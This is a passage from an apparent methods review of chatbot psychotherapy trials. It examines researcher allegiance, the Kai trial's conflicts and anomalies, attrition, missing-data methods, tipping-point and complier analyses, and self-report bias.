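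Reviewers can't measure an investigator's belief in a treatment directly, so they infer it from the published record. They check whether the investigator developed the treatment, argued for it in earlier papers, or trained or supervised the therapists who delivered it. For *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy* (Dragioti, Dimoliatis and colleagues, 2015), two reviewers read each trial's introduction, methods and reference list without looking at the results, and scored allegiance from 0 to 5. A trial scored 5 if an author had both developed the therapy and trained or supervised the therapists, and 4 if an author had only developed it. For the main analysis, any score above 0 counted as allegiance.

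The two reviewers agreed on 216 of 240 trials, so the coding is fairly reliable. It is less clear that the coding captures belief, since some developers are sceptical of their own work and some outsiders are devoted to it.

Readers usually can't rely on investigators to declare an allegiance. In a companion paper, also from 2015, Dragioti and two of the same colleagues found 793 psychotherapy trials with signs of allegiance. The investigators had disclosed it in only 25 of those trials, about 3%.

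### How strongly allegiance goes with results

Munder, Brütsch and colleagues (2013), in *Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research*, pooled 30 meta-analyses and found an average correlation of 0.262 between allegiance and outcome. Treatments tended to do better in the hands of people who favoured them. A correlation, r, converts to a standardised difference:

$$d = \frac{2r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2}} = \frac{2 \times 0.262}{\sqrt{1 - 0.262^2}} \approx 0.54$$

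This formula assumes equal numbers of trials with and without allegiance. If only a fifth had allegiance, the same correlation would imply a difference of 0.68.

The 0.54 is a correlation across trials, so it is measured against the spread of trial results, not the spread of patients' scores. If trial results typically vary around their average with a standard deviation of 0.3, allegiance inflates a treatment's effect size by 0.54 × 0.3, or about 0.16. Reading 0.54 itself as the inflation would greatly overstate it.

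Dragioti and colleagues arrived at nearly the same figure by another route. They took 30 Cochrane meta-analyses of psychotherapies, covering 240 trials, and within each one compared the trials that showed allegiance with those that did not. The odds ratio in favour of the treatment was 1.31 times as large in trials with allegiance (interval 1.03 to 1.66). The conversion they used between odds ratios and standardised differences gives

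$$\ln(1.31) \times \frac{\sqrt{3}}{\pi} \approx 0.15$$

with an interval from 0.02 to 0.28. That is about half of the inflation that comes from using a waiting list instead of usual care. The average also hides a good deal of disagreement. Trials with allegiance had the larger effects in 18 of the meta-analyses and the smaller effects in the other 12.

The inflation was much larger when the investigator had developed the treatment and also trained or supervised the therapists. The ratio was then 2.39, equivalent to about 0.48, but it rests on six comparisons and its interval runs from 1.15 to 4.99. For CBT, which most therapeutic chatbots teach, the ratio was only 1.07 (0.85 to 1.34). Taken at face value, that interval makes an inflation of more than about 0.16 unlikely. However, Dragioti and colleagues had to leave out nine meta-analyses in which every trial showed allegiance, because there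 were no trials without it for comparison. They also excluded web-based treatments, so their estimate does not come from software.

### Bias, or knowing what works

Researchers may come to favour a treatment because it works, so an association between allegiance and results does not necessarily mean that allegiance distorts results. A developer who tried six versions of a chatbot and kept the best has good reason to believe in it, and a trial is not biased just because it confirms this belief. Some researchers therefore argue that adjusting results for allegiance would remove real benefits from the estimates.

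Munder, Flückiger and colleagues (2012) tested this argument in *Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments?* They looked only at trials that compared trauma-focused therapies for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) with one another, on the grounds that these therapies are about equally effective. If researchers simply favour what works, their allegiance should not predict which of two equally effective treatments does better in a trial. Allegiance did predict the results, and explained about 12% of the variation in them. This is the best evidence that allegiance biases trials, but it comes from only 29 comparisons and depends on the therapies being equally effective. If some are slightly better, and researchers know which, allegiance could predict the results without biasing them.

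Bias should also distort results more in trials with weaker methods. *Testing the allegiance bias hypothesis* (2011), from the same group, found that the link between allegiance and outcome was stronger in such trials. Dragioti and colleagues did not. In their data, allegiance was associated with larger effects in high-quality trials and smaller effects in low-quality ones, though neither result was statistically significant. Allegiance made no difference in trials that checked whether therapists delivered the treatment as planned (a ratio of 0.99), but it did in trials that did not check (1.54). This would fit a bias that works through poor delivery, but the two intervals overlap too much to establish that.

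Other studies have found little or no allegiance effect. A meta-analysis of trials of cognitive processing therapy, a treatment for PTSD, found no significant effect, and an older review of cognitive therapy found no substantial one. Both concern structured treatments with detailed manuals, as does the null result for CBT. A manual may leave an enthusiast less room to influence what happens in the session. Or nearly everyone who tests these treatments may favour them, leaving reviewers too few neutral trials to detect a difference. When Munder and colleagues pooled the 30 meta-analyses, they also found that the strength of the association varied with the reviewers' own commitment to the idea that allegiance is a source of bias.

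An average inflation of around 0.15 seems plausible, some of it due to bias and some to sound judgement. Readers can't correct a particular trial's result by subtracting that average. It is more useful to ask how a stake in the chatbot could have affected the trial, and then check whether it did.

### How a stake can change a result

A weak comparison treatment is an obvious source of bias in psychotherapy trials. Investigators who believe in one therapy may, even unintentionally, train the other therapists less well, supervise them less closely, or choose a version of the other treatment that few specialists would recommend. A chatbot's developers face the same temptation whenever they design the human therapy, app or reading material that their product is compared with.

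A therapist who knows that the inventor is watching may try harder, whereas a chatbot runs the same code either way. The figure of 2.39 for developers who train or supervise therapists may therefore be a poor guide to chatbots. But staff can still be enthusiastic when they recruit participants, explain the product, send reminders and sometimes step into conversations.

The choice of outcomes matters as much in chatbot trials as in therapy trials. If a trial measures six unrelated outcomes and the treatment affects none of them, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%. Investigators can then report the favourable outcome most prominently. They can also choose which participants to exclude, how to fill in missing scores, and which starting differences to adjust for. Someone hoping for a benefit may stop trying alternatives once an analysis shows one. A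 company also has a commercial reason to leave failed trials unpublished.

Developers can also influence results in ways specific to software. A developer can change the product during a trial, for instance by rewriting its instructions after reading some disappointing conversations. Participants who join in May may then use a different chatbot from those who joined in March, even though it has the same name. The developer usually holds the usage records and decides what counts as an active user. The product can also display weekly messages telling participants how much better they are doing, before they fill in the questionnaire used to judge whether it works.

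### The Kai trial

Kai is a chatbot that works inside WhatsApp or iMessage and combines prepared exercises with open-ended conversation. In *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (April 2026), Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues randomly assigned 995 distressed Israeli university students to Kai (336), group therapy (331) or a waiting list (328) for 12 weeks. At the end, Kai users scored 2.17 points lower for anxiety on the GAD-7 than the therapy group (interval 1.67 to 2.67) and 2.15 points lower than the waiting list. For depression, they scored 1.99 points lower on the PHQ-9 than the waiting list, but not significantly lower than the therapy group. PTSD symptoms did not differ. Three months later, Kai users still scored 1.65 points lower for anxiety than the therapy group, according to ReachMD.

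The lead investigator, Anat Shoshani, is a professor at Reichman University. HCPLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD* and Dolan's (2026) *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* both report that she is also chief psychologist at Kai.ai, the company behind the chatbot. Neither article gives her start date, so she may not have held the job when the trial began. Reichman University's press release, *Therapy at your fingertips*, describes the study as a collaboration with the Kai.ai platform.

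The trial's public registry entry, ISRCTN's *Testing an AI emotional support companion for university students' psychological wellbeing* (2025), identifies Shoshani only by her university post and describes the study as self-funded. Anyone who checked only the registry would see no commercial link. The plan filed with it, Reichman University's *Effectiveness of Kai AI Companion for Student Wellbeing* (2025), predicts that Kai will do at least as well as traditional therapy. Such plans normally include a hypothesis, but reviewers also code this kind of statement as allegiance.

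#### Was the therapy a fair rival?

A second paper from the same registered trial makes it possible to look more closely. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health*, give average scores for each group:

| | Anxiety at start | Anxiety at 12 weeks | Depression at start | Depression at 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
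| Kai | 7.22 | 6.31 | 7.64 | 6.72 |
| Group therapy | 7.47 | 8.65 | 8.15 | 7.88 |
| Waiting list | 7.50 | 8.66 | 7.91 | 8.90 |

Anxiety fell by about 0.9 points among Kai users and rose by about 1.2 points in both other groups, so more than half of Kai's advantage comes from other students getting worse. The trial shows that Kai did better than a group therapy that had no measurable benefit over a waiting list. That is much weaker than showing that a chatbot treats anxiety better than therapists do.

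Most of the evidence suggests that the investigators ran the therapy competently. Licensed clinical psychologists led 12 weekly 90-minute sessions, and students attended an average of 10.3. The psychologists delivered more than 90% of the planned content, by the trial's own ratings, and 91% of the students called the sessions helpful. The therapy group also improved more than the waiting-list group on depression and well-being.

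But each group had about 20 members, which left little time per person, and the programme drew on at least five schools of therapy. Kai adapted its exercises to each user. A team devoted to group therapy might have chosen smaller groups and one established treatment for anxiety. Shoshani told HCPLive that she would not present the result as showing that AI is better than therapy. She suggested that a weekly group may have been too little for some students during prolonged stress in Israel.

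#### Was the analysis fixed in advance?

The investigators registered the trial on 12 May 2025. ISRCTN lists 10 May as the date of first enrolment, but according to the second paper, data collection began on 10 April. Registration was late on either date, but it came before any student could have finished 12 weeks of treatment, so the investigators could not have chosen their outcomes after seeing the final results.

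The investigators had a lot of choice in what to report. The registry lists six primary outcomes, but the main paper's abstract lists five. It omits substance use, which the investigators had predicted Kai would reduce. They also planned a second experiment comparing Kai with individual counselling, a harder test, but by April 2026 the registry linked to no results from it. The registry entry has no separate statistical analysis plan, and the filed protocol devotes one paragraph to the analysis.

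Six outcomes and two comparison groups make twelve comparisons, so a false positive among them would not be surprising. But the anxiety result is too large relative to its uncertainty to be explained by chance, even across twelve comparisons.

Other details are harder to reconcile. The main paper reports 995 randomised students and the second paper 977, with slightly different numbers in every group. The second paper has scores for all 977 at 12 weeks, although 39% of Kai users had stopped using the chatbot by then. Course credit may have kept students answering. The protocol called for filling in missing scores by multiple imputation, which replaces each gap with several plausible values, but the second paper's description of its methods does not mention this. Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* reports that about 35% of each group had left the study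 three months later.

The waiting-list results were also strange. Of the 110 waiting students who began with an anxiety score of 10 or more, only eight scored below 10 after 12 weeks. Regression to the mean would normally bring more people than that below the threshold, and on the PTSD questionnaire 54% of waiting students who started above the threshold ended below it. Rising stress in the country could have kept anxiety high, but only without also raising PTSD scores, which fell slightly. There may be an innocent explanation that an outside statistician could look for in the raw data, but the investigators provide the data only on request.

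#### Less interest in seeing a therapist

Dolan reports that Kai users became less likely to say they intended to seek traditional therapy. The investigators had predicted this, proposing that students would feel less need for therapy because their mental health had improved. If so, the decline is a benefit. But Kai users' anxiety and depression scores each fell by less than one point on average in this trial, which is a weak reason to stop looking for a therapist, and a student who stops may miss out on a more effective treatment.

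A company selling an alternative to therapy has an interest in the first reading, and therapists have an interest in the second. The trial measured intentions, so it cannot show whether anyone who needed care went without it. Investigators could find out by recording which participants later saw a therapist and how they fared.

#### What the conflict implies

Shoshani's position at the company does not show that the result is false. A computer assigned the students to groups, and a research assistant with no tie to the company ran the procedure. Students rated their own symptoms online, so no employee could skew the scores. These precautions would have made it hard for a developer to manufacture the difference between Kai and the waiting list, which had an effect size of about 0.43 for anxiety and about 0.35 for depression.

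Subtracting the average allegiance inflation of 0.15 would leave an effect on anxiety of 0.28. Subtracting the 0.48 found for developers who also trained or supervised therapists would leave no effect, which mainly shows that such corrections can't settle much. Amandeep Jutla, a Columbia University psychiatrist quoted by The Washington Times (2026), said it was unclear whether people actually felt less depressed or anxious. That objection would apply just as much if the investigators had no connection with Kai.

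The conflict of interest matters most where the investigators had discretion. They designed the group therapy that Kai was compared with and chose which outcomes to emphasize. Kai also gave its users weekly feedback on their progress, including changes in their symptoms, which might have influenced how they rated themselves. The comparison with the waiting list is reasonable evidence of a modest benefit for mildly distressed students. The comparison with group therapy needs to be repeated by researchers with no stake in the result.

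### Remedies

Independent replication is the best remedy because it addresses every route by which a stake in the product can bias the results. The new team should have no role in the product and no funding that the developer controls, and it should publish whatever it finds. It also needs enough participants to detect a smaller effect than the original trial reported. By the sample-size formula for comparing two groups, about 85 people per group would suffice if Kai's true effect on anxiety were 0.43, but about 340 per group would be needed if the effect were half that. A replication with 85 per group could easily miss the smaller effect, so a null result would prove little.

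An independent trial still requires the developer to supply one version of the chatbot and leave it unchanged, but companies revise their products faster than universities run trials. Independent testers can also be biased. A team that dislikes chatbots might give participants poor instructions or compare the chatbot with an unusually strong treatment.

Opposing teams can address this by running a trial together. Kai's developers would set up the chatbot, psychologists who believe in group therapy would design and deliver the therapy, and both sides would agree on the outcomes and the analysis before the first participant joined. A third party would assign the participants and hold the data. Neither side could complain that the other had sabotaged its treatment. These collaborations take a long time to negotiate, and a company already selling its product has little reason to enter one.

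Blinding the analysts takes far fewer resources. Someone outside the analysis labels the groups A, B and C, and the analysts decide on every exclusion and adjustment before learning which group had the chatbot. Shoshani and colleagues report doing this, although their registry entry had specified blinding only for the outcomes assessor, which does little to prevent bias when participants rate themselves. Analysts can often guess the groups anyway, since only chatbot users have message counts, so they should run the main comparison before anyone opens the usage records. Blinding the analysts also can't correct for comparing the chatbot with a weak treatment.

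A registered analysis plan restricts choices that blinding leaves open. It should specify one primary outcome, when investigators will measure it, which statistical model they will use and how they will handle missing data. It should also record which version of the chatbot is being tested and under what conditions the developer may change it. Investigators have to file the plan before enrolment, and readers have to compare it with the published paper, because registration alone does not stop anyone from dropping an outcome.

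Declaring interests is easy and helps readers decide what to check most closely. The declaration should cover who designed the chatbot, who wrote its training material, and who was paid. It does not reduce the bias those interests create, and readers have no reliable way to correct for that bias.

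## People who drop out or stop using the chatbot

Attrition and non-use are separate problems in chatbot trials. Attrition means participants stop giving outcome data, so nobody knows how they fared. Non-use means they stop using the chatbot, or never start, though they may still fill in every questionnaire. The Kai trial had a lot of non-use but, according to one of its two papers, no attrition by week 12.

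Dropout can undo the balance that random assignment creates. If people who find the chatbot useless leave the trial and people who like it stay, researchers end up comparing mostly satisfied users with a group that went through no such selection. This can happen even when dropout rates are equal. If 20 people leave each group, the chatbot group may have lost people the chatbot didn't help, while the waiting-list group lost people who recovered and lost interest in the study.

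Non-use doesn't bias a trial if the investigators collect everyone's scores and analyze everyone in the group they were assigned to. The trial then estimates the effect of offering people the chatbot. If many people ignore the offer, that effect will be smaller than the effect of using the chatbot. Removing the non-users from the chatbot group biases the comparison, because investigators can't identify and remove the people in the comparison group who would also have ignored the chatbot.

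### How common attrition and non-use are

Trials of mental health apps typically lose about a quarter of their participants. Across 70 trials, Linardon and Fuller-Tyszkiewicz (2020), in *Attrition and adherence in smartphone-delivered interventions for mental health problems*, found average attrition of 24.1% at short-term follow-up and 35.5% at longer-term follow-up. *Dropout rates in clinical trials of smartphone apps for depressive symptoms* (2020) found an average of 26.2% across 18 trials, which rose to 47.8% after an adjustment for publication bias. The adjustment relies on guesses about the results of unpublished trials, so the higher figure is a sign that dropout may be underestimated, not a reliable estimate of it. But larger trials did have higher dropout rates, which suggests that dropout is unusually low in the small trials that get published.

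*Identifying what works in mental health apps through meta-regression analyses* (Kraiss, Fiß and colleagues, 2026) covers a newer and much bigger set of 169 app trials with 41,807 participants. Across these trials, 28.0% of people in the app groups dropped out, compared with 23.7% in the comparison groups.

The best figures for chatbots come from 41 trials, most of them of rule-based programs, that Jabir, Lin and colleagues (2024) pooled in *Attrition in Conversational Agent–Delivered Mental Health Interventions*. On average, 21.8% of the people assigned to a chatbot dropped out (interval 16.7% to 27.4%), though individual trials ranged from none to 71%. The odds of dropping out were 1.28 times as high in the chatbot groups as in the comparison groups (1.10 to 1.48). (The paper labels its ratios as logarithms but interprets them as ordinary odds ratios, which is the only reading that makes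 sense.)

That imbalance depended on the comparison group. In trials of up to eight weeks, the odds of dropping out were 1.52 times as high with the chatbot as on a waiting list, but 0.96 times as high as with an active control. People on a waiting list have a reason to stay because they have yet to receive the chatbot, which bored users in the other group have already tried. Trials that use a waiting list, the comparison that makes a chatbot look most effective, therefore also tend to have the most uneven dropout between groups.

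Non-use is harder to assess. According to *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots*, a 2026 review, only some trials report how often people logged in or whether they finished the programme. Many papers also use "attrition" and "dropout" interchangeably. *Retention and Engagement in Culturally Adapted Digital Mental Health Interventions*, also from 2026, uses "attrition" for loss to follow-up (a median of 18.4%) and "dropout" for not completing the programme (18.7%).

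One recent trial of a generative chatbot kept good records of both. McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, tested Limbic Care, an app made by the company that employs several of them. They assigned 322 American adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression to the app and 218 to a digital workbook with the same CBT content, and encouraged everyone to use the material four times a week. Average use per person was as follows:

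| | Week 1 | Week 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Times the app was opened | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| Minutes in the app | 20.6 | 5.2 |
| Times the workbook was opened | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Minutes in the workbook | 6.8 | 0.5 |

Attrition was modest and balanced, with 83% of people in each group answering the final questionnaire, but use of the app fell by about two thirds. A reader who saw only the 83% might assume that most participants were still doing their exercises. Limbic users averaged only an hour in total, compared with six hours for Therabot users, but the Limbic users got a weekly survey instead of daily prompts.

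Many people in the trial that compared ChatMind with ChatGPT didn't finish their sessions, and it is unclear how many also left the study. In the text of their paper, Kuta and colleagues report that 64% of the ChatMind group, 60% of the ChatGPT group and 65% of the waiting group answered the final survey. But a table in the same paper counts 66%, 47% and 44% of these groups as dropouts. Unfinished sessions can't explain the discrepancy, since the waiting group had no sessions to finish. Attrition was about equal across the groups according to the text, but much worse for ChatMind according to the table.

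### Three assumptions about missing scores

Any analysis of a trial with missing scores makes some assumption about them, including an analysis that simply ignores them. Statisticians distinguish three.

| Assumption | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | Leaving is unrelated to how people fare | A software fault deletes every tenth questionnaire |
| Missing at random | The recorded data explain any link between leaving and outcome | Severely depressed people leave more often, but among people with the same starting score, leavers and stayers fare alike |
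| Missing not at random | Leaving depends on the unseen outcome, even among people with the same recorded data | Someone gets worse in the last week and can't face the final questionnaire |

The name "missing at random" is misleading, because the assumption allows people to leave for systematic reasons as long as the investigators recorded those reasons. No test can tell whether it is true, since that would require the missing scores. Tests can only provide evidence against the stricter assumption that scores are missing completely at random, and they have little power in small trials. Kuta and colleagues ran such a test and could not reject the stricter assumption (P = 0.06). But they also found that older participants were less likely to answer the final survey, and people who began with a favourable view of AI were more likely to answer it. The people who stayed were therefore not a random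 selection, and they may have been more inclined than the rest to think that a chatbot had helped.

Researchers have checked these assumptions more directly in internet-delivered CBT, where people work through online lessons. Karin, Dear and colleagues (2018), in *Wish You Were Here*, studied 820 participants in three trials, of whom 138 gave no data at the end of treatment. Three months later the team managed to survey 55 of the 138. Their depression scores averaged 8.1 on the PHQ-9. Various methods of filling in the gap would have predicted:

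| Method | Predicted PHQ-9 score |
|---|---|
| Assume missing completely at random | 5.9 |
| Adjust for starting score and number of lessons completed | 7.5 |
| Carry forward each person's last recorded score | 10.0 |
| Carry forward each person's starting score | 13.8 |
| Actual average of the 55 people | 8.1 |

Ignoring who had left made the missing people look over 2 points healthier than they were. Adjusting for starting score and lessons completed removed most of that error. The team took this as refuting the idea that scores were missing not at random, but the evidence is too weak for that. The interval around 8.1 was wide, from 6.5 to 10.1. The 83 people who never replied had similar starting scores to the 55 who did, but they may well have been doing worse.

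In routine care, patients who completed fewer lessons were also more likely to have missing scores. Karin, Crane and colleagues (2021), in *Predictors, Outcomes, and Statistical Solutions of Missing Cases in Web-Based Psychotherapy*, studied 6,701 patients of an Australian online clinic, 36% of whom gave no data after treatment. Scores were missing for 10% of those who had completed all five modules and for 95% of those who had completed only one. Patients who completed fewer modules also improved less. A trial that doesn't record how much participants use the treatment therefore lacks one of the best clues to what the missing scores would have been.

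#### Multiple imputation and mixed models

Most good trials now handle missing scores in one of two ways. With multiple imputation, a computer predicts each missing score from the recorded data and adds random variation, because real scores scatter around any prediction. It does this many times to produce, say, 20 complete versions of the data. The researchers analyse each version and average the results. The uncertainty of that average is

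$$T = W + \left(1 + \frac{1}{m}\right)B$$

where m is the number of versions, W is the average squared standard error within a version, and B is the variance of the estimates between versions. If the recorded data predict the missing scores poorly, the versions disagree, B is large, and the confidence interval widens.

A mixed model estimates each group's average course over time from whatever scores people gave, without filling in missing ones, so someone who left in week four still contributes four weeks of data. McFadyen and colleagues used this method.

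Both methods normally assume that scores are missing at random, given the data included in the analysis. Frequent questionnaires make this more believable, because they usually record some of the decline when a person gets worse before leaving. McFadyen's team gave questionnaires every week. Kuta's team, which also used a mixed model, measured symptoms only at the start and the end, so the model had a starting score but no later symptom scores for anyone who left. Researchers can use usage records to impute missing scores in the chatbot group, but they should leave those records out of the final comparison between groups, for reasons explained below in the discussion of heavy users.

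Carrying the last score forward used to be common. Every social phobia trial in *Adherence in Internet Interventions for Anxiety and Depression*, a 2009 review, had used it. The method usually gives a cautious estimate of improvement within a single group, as Karin's figures show, but it is not always cautious when comparing groups. The first Woebot trial lost a far larger share of its ebook group than of its Woebot group. Using the missing students' starting scores as their final scores would leave out any natural recovery for many more people in the ebook group, which would make the chatbot look better.

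### Intention-to-treat and completer analyses

An intention-to-treat analysis counts everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they used the treatment. A completer analysis, often called per-protocol, counts only people who did what the investigators asked, on the reasoning that a treatment can hardly help people who don't take it. People who finish a programme tend to be more motivated and better organised, or to have been improving anyway, so the investigators end up comparing a select group with everyone in the other group.

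Among trials that reported both analyses, Linardon and Fuller-Tyszkiewicz found that the effect sizes differed by "only" 0.18 on average. If the completer analyses gave the larger effects, as one would expect, this difference is about the same as the average inflation from researcher allegiance, and a substantial part of an effect of 0.4.

In the ChatMind trial, ChatMind did slightly better than ChatGPT on depression in the intention-to-treat analysis but slightly worse among completers. Neither difference was close to significant, but the reversal would have mattered if a company had picked one analysis for its advertisement.

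Dropout can still bias a trial labeled "intention-to-treat", because keeping people in their assigned groups doesn't supply their missing scores. Kraiss and colleagues found that 67% of the 169 app trials reported an analysis that followed the principle, but they rated only 47% at low risk of bias from dropout. Researchers also sometimes exclude people despite using the label. McFadyen's team removed nine people from the workbook group because they had been exposed to both treatments, and called the result a modified intention-to-treat sample. Removing nine people out of 540 probably changed the results little, but a strict intention-to-treat analysis would have included them.

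Across 30 trials, Lau, Ang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence–Based Psychotherapeutic Intervention on Psychological Outcomes*, found no significant relation between a trial's attrition rate and the size of its effect. This is mildly reassuring, but 30 trials is few for such a test, and bias from dropout depends more on who leaves each group than on how many leave overall.

### Tipping-point analysis

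Since nobody can verify an assumption about missing scores, a sensible alternative is a tipping-point analysis, which calculates how bad those scores would have to be to overturn the result.

In an invented trial with 100 people in each group, 40 leave the chatbot group and 15 leave the comparison group. The 60 who stay in the chatbot group improve by an average of 6 points on a depression scale and the 85 who stay in the comparison group improve by 3, so the apparent effect is 3 points.

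Let x be the average improvement of the 40 people who left the chatbot group, and y that of the 15 who left the comparison group. The effect in everyone assigned is then

$$(0.60 \times 6 + 0.40x) - (0.85 \times 3 + 0.15y) = 1.05 + 0.40x - 0.15y$$

Suppose that the comparison group's dropouts improved by 3 points, like those who stayed. The result now depends on x:

| Average change among chatbot dropouts | Effect of the chatbot |
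|---|---|
| Improved by 6, like those who stayed | 3.0 points |
| Improved by 3, like the comparison group | 1.8 points |
| No change | 0.6 points |
| Worsened by 1.5 | 0 |

The tipping point is a worsening of 1.5 points. If the chatbot dropouts worsened by more than that, the chatbot group as a whole did worse than the comparison group, even though a completer analysis would still show a benefit of 3 points.

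The result would lose statistical significance much sooner. Only 145 people gave data, so if individual changes have a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard error is about 5 × √(1/60 + 1/85), or 0.84. The effect then has to exceed about 1.65 points to be significant, which requires the chatbot dropouts to have improved by at least 2.6 points. The result would therefore no longer be significant if people who quit the chatbot did slightly worse than people who never had it.

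Deciding whether a tipping point is plausible takes judgement, but evidence from similar treatments can help. The 55 people whom Karin's team reached in 2018 had improved by about 5.6 points since the start, compared with about 6.4 in the whole sample, so a worsening of 1.5 points looks unlikely for the average dropout. An improvement of less than 2.6 points is plausible in the invented trial, since even the people who stayed in the comparison group improved by only 3. The chatbot in that trial therefore probably didn't do harm on average, but its benefit could be anything from large to negligible.

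Investigators should vary both x and y and report the results for every combination. Varying only one leaves out the cases in which the comparison group's dropouts did unusually well.

### Why heavy use is not a dose

Developers like to report that people who used a chatbot more improved more. Because users choose how much they use a chatbot, this is weaker evidence that it works than a drug trial in which patients assigned a higher dose did better.

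That choice can produce the pattern in several ways even if the chatbot has no effect. People whose depression is lifting have more energy for exercises. Conscientious people may both log in more and look after themselves better. People who feel worse in week two and quit don't become heavy users, so the heavy users are partly people who didn't get worse. The association can also be in the opposite direction, as in the trial of Rosie, where more use was associated with more anxiety.

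The Limbic trial is a good test of whether use causes improvement, because it has both a correlation between the two and an experiment. McFadyen and colleagues split each group at its median time of use and found that the heavier users in both groups improved faster, by about 0.15 points a week on the anxiety scale, or 0.9 points over six weeks. They argued that the improvement was therefore probably due to the materials and not solely to regression to the mean. That may be right, but motivated people would show the same pattern with any material. The workbook group averaged only 16 minutes in total, so its heavier half can't have averaged more than about 32. If minutes of CBT were driving the improvement, the association would probably have been weaker in that group than in the app group, which averaged an hour, but the trial detected no such difference.

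People were randomly assigned to the app or the workbook, and the app group spent 3.8 times as long on theirs but did not improve more. Depression scores fell by 2.67 points in the app group and 2.68 in the workbook group, and anxiety scores fell by 2.46 and 3.13 points, respectively. A minute with an app is not equivalent to a minute with a workbook, and 10% of the workbook group printed it out, so some of their use was not recorded. Still, because assignment was random, this is better evidence than the correlation, and it suggests that extra time in the app did little for symptoms.

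The same caution applies to the finding that anxiety fell more in people who did more of the app's "guided sessions". Participants chose whether to do them, and McFadyen and colleagues present the result as a hypothesis for further study. To test it, researchers would need to randomly assign some users to have guided sessions and others not, or vary how many sessions each person may have.

### The effect on people who comply

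A patient who intends to use a chatbot may reasonably want to know what it does for people who use it. Researchers can use random assignment to estimate this without a biased comparison of users and non-users.

Suppose that all 200 people in another invented trial give final scores, and that 60 of the 100 people offered the chatbot use it. The chatbot group improves by 5 points and the comparison group, which has no access to it, by 3.8, so the effect of the offer is 1.2 points. Because of randomisation, about 60 people in the comparison group would also have used the chatbot if offered it. If the offer made no difference to people who ignored it, the whole 1.2 points must come from the 60% who complied:

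$$\text{effect among compliers} = \frac{\text{effect of the offer}}{\text{share of the chatbot group who used it}} = \frac{1.2}{0.6} = 2.0$$

If some of the comparison group get hold of the chatbot anyway, their share is subtracted from the bottom of the fraction.

Now suppose that the 60 users improved by 6.5 points and the 40 non-users by 2.75. Comparing the users with the whole comparison group, which improved by 3.8 points, gives an effect of 2.7 points. This is 0.7 points too high, because people inclined to use the chatbot would have improved more than average even without it. Their counterparts in the comparison group improved by 4.5 points.

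The method works only if being offered the chatbot affects people solely through their use of it, which is doubtful if non-users also get reminders or encouraging calls from staff. The result also depends on how investigators define a complier. If they count only people who finished all nine sessions, those who finished eight are treated as having had no benefit, and their improvement is attributed to the people who finished. Counting anyone who used the chatbot at all is safer but gives a less interesting answer.

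Dividing by 0.6 enlarges both the estimate and its confidence interval, so it can't turn a null result into evidence of a benefit. In the Limbic trial, the difference in depression was 0.01 points, and dividing that by any plausible rate of compliance still wouldn't show a benefit over the workbook. The calculation also needs final scores from people who stopped using the chatbot, and those scores are the most likely to be missing.

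### Keeping people in the trial

In a run-in period, volunteers complete a task before randomisation, such as answering questionnaires for a week, and only those who manage it enter the trial. This reduces attrition without unbalancing the groups, because everyone goes through it before assignment. However, the results apply only to people who answer questionnaires reliably. A run-in that uses the chatbot itself is much harder to defend, because it screens out people who dislike the product or feel worse after using it, and the comparison group then consists of people who have already tried the chatbot and had it taken away.

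Paying people for assessments is simpler. McFadyen's team paid £9 an hour for completing surveys, with a £3 bonus for completing all six, and told participants that their use of the app or workbook would not affect their pay. This probably helps to explain why 83% still answered when many had nearly stopped using the material. The team also recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money, so other trials may not match that figure. The wider evidence is mixed. Linardon and Fuller-Tyszkiewicz found significantly lower attrition in trials that paid participants, while the 2020 review of depression apps found no difference between paid and unpaid assessments. Neither compared people randomly assigned to be paid or unpaid. Paying for completed assessments seems worth the money, provided that both groups get the same amount. But paying people to use the chatbot,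 as the Rosie trial did, makes it look more engaging than it would be outside the trial.

The most useful thing investigators can do is keep contacting people who have quit. Stopping the chatbot should never end someone's part in the study, and people who didn't complete a set of emailed questionnaires may still answer a two-minute phone call. If there isn't enough money to follow up with everyone, investigators can focus on a random sample of the dropouts. In the first invented trial, suppose that investigators picked 20 of the 40 chatbot dropouts at random, reached all of them, and found an average improvement of 1 point. On the same assumption about the comparison group as before, the estimated effect would be 1 point, based on data about the dropouts instead of a guess. Reaching all 20 is optimistic, since Karin's team got answers from only 40% of its missing participants. But even a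 partial follow-up narrows the range of tipping points that readers have to take seriously, and it lets investigators ask whether people left because the chatbot had upset them.

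## Self-reported outcomes, expectations and blinding

Even when every participant answers the final questionnaire, their answers can be biased because they usually know whether they got the chatbot. Randomisation cannot keep the groups alike once participants learn whether they will get the new treatment or go without it.

### How knowing the assignment can change the score

Miguel, Harrer and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reports vs clinician ratings of efficacies of psychotherapies for depression*, distinguish two biases that can arise when participants know whether they received the chatbot. Performance bias affects people's actual outcomes. Someone with the chatbot may feel hopeful and sleep better as a result, while someone without it may feel disappointed or look for help elsewhere. Assessment bias changes only the rating, as when a person who feels the same as before reports improvement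 because they think the treatment should have worked.

A small shift in how people rate their symptoms can look like a treatment effect. On the PHQ-9, ticking "several days" instead of "more than half the days" for two of the nine symptoms lowers the total by 2 points. If chatbot users, but not the comparison group, shifted their answers this much on average without feeling any better, the trial would report a benefit about as large as those in several published chatbot trials.

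Self-reports apparently don't exaggerate the benefit of psychotherapy for depression, although one would expect them to. Miguel and colleagues pooled 91 trials (7,250 participants) that measured depression both by questionnaire and by a clinician's rating. The average effect was 0.75 by self-report and 0.87 by clinician rating, a difference of 0.12 (interval 0.03 to 0.21). Clinicians who did not know which group patients were in still found effects 0.10 larger than patients did. In trials of general adult populations, the two methods agreed.

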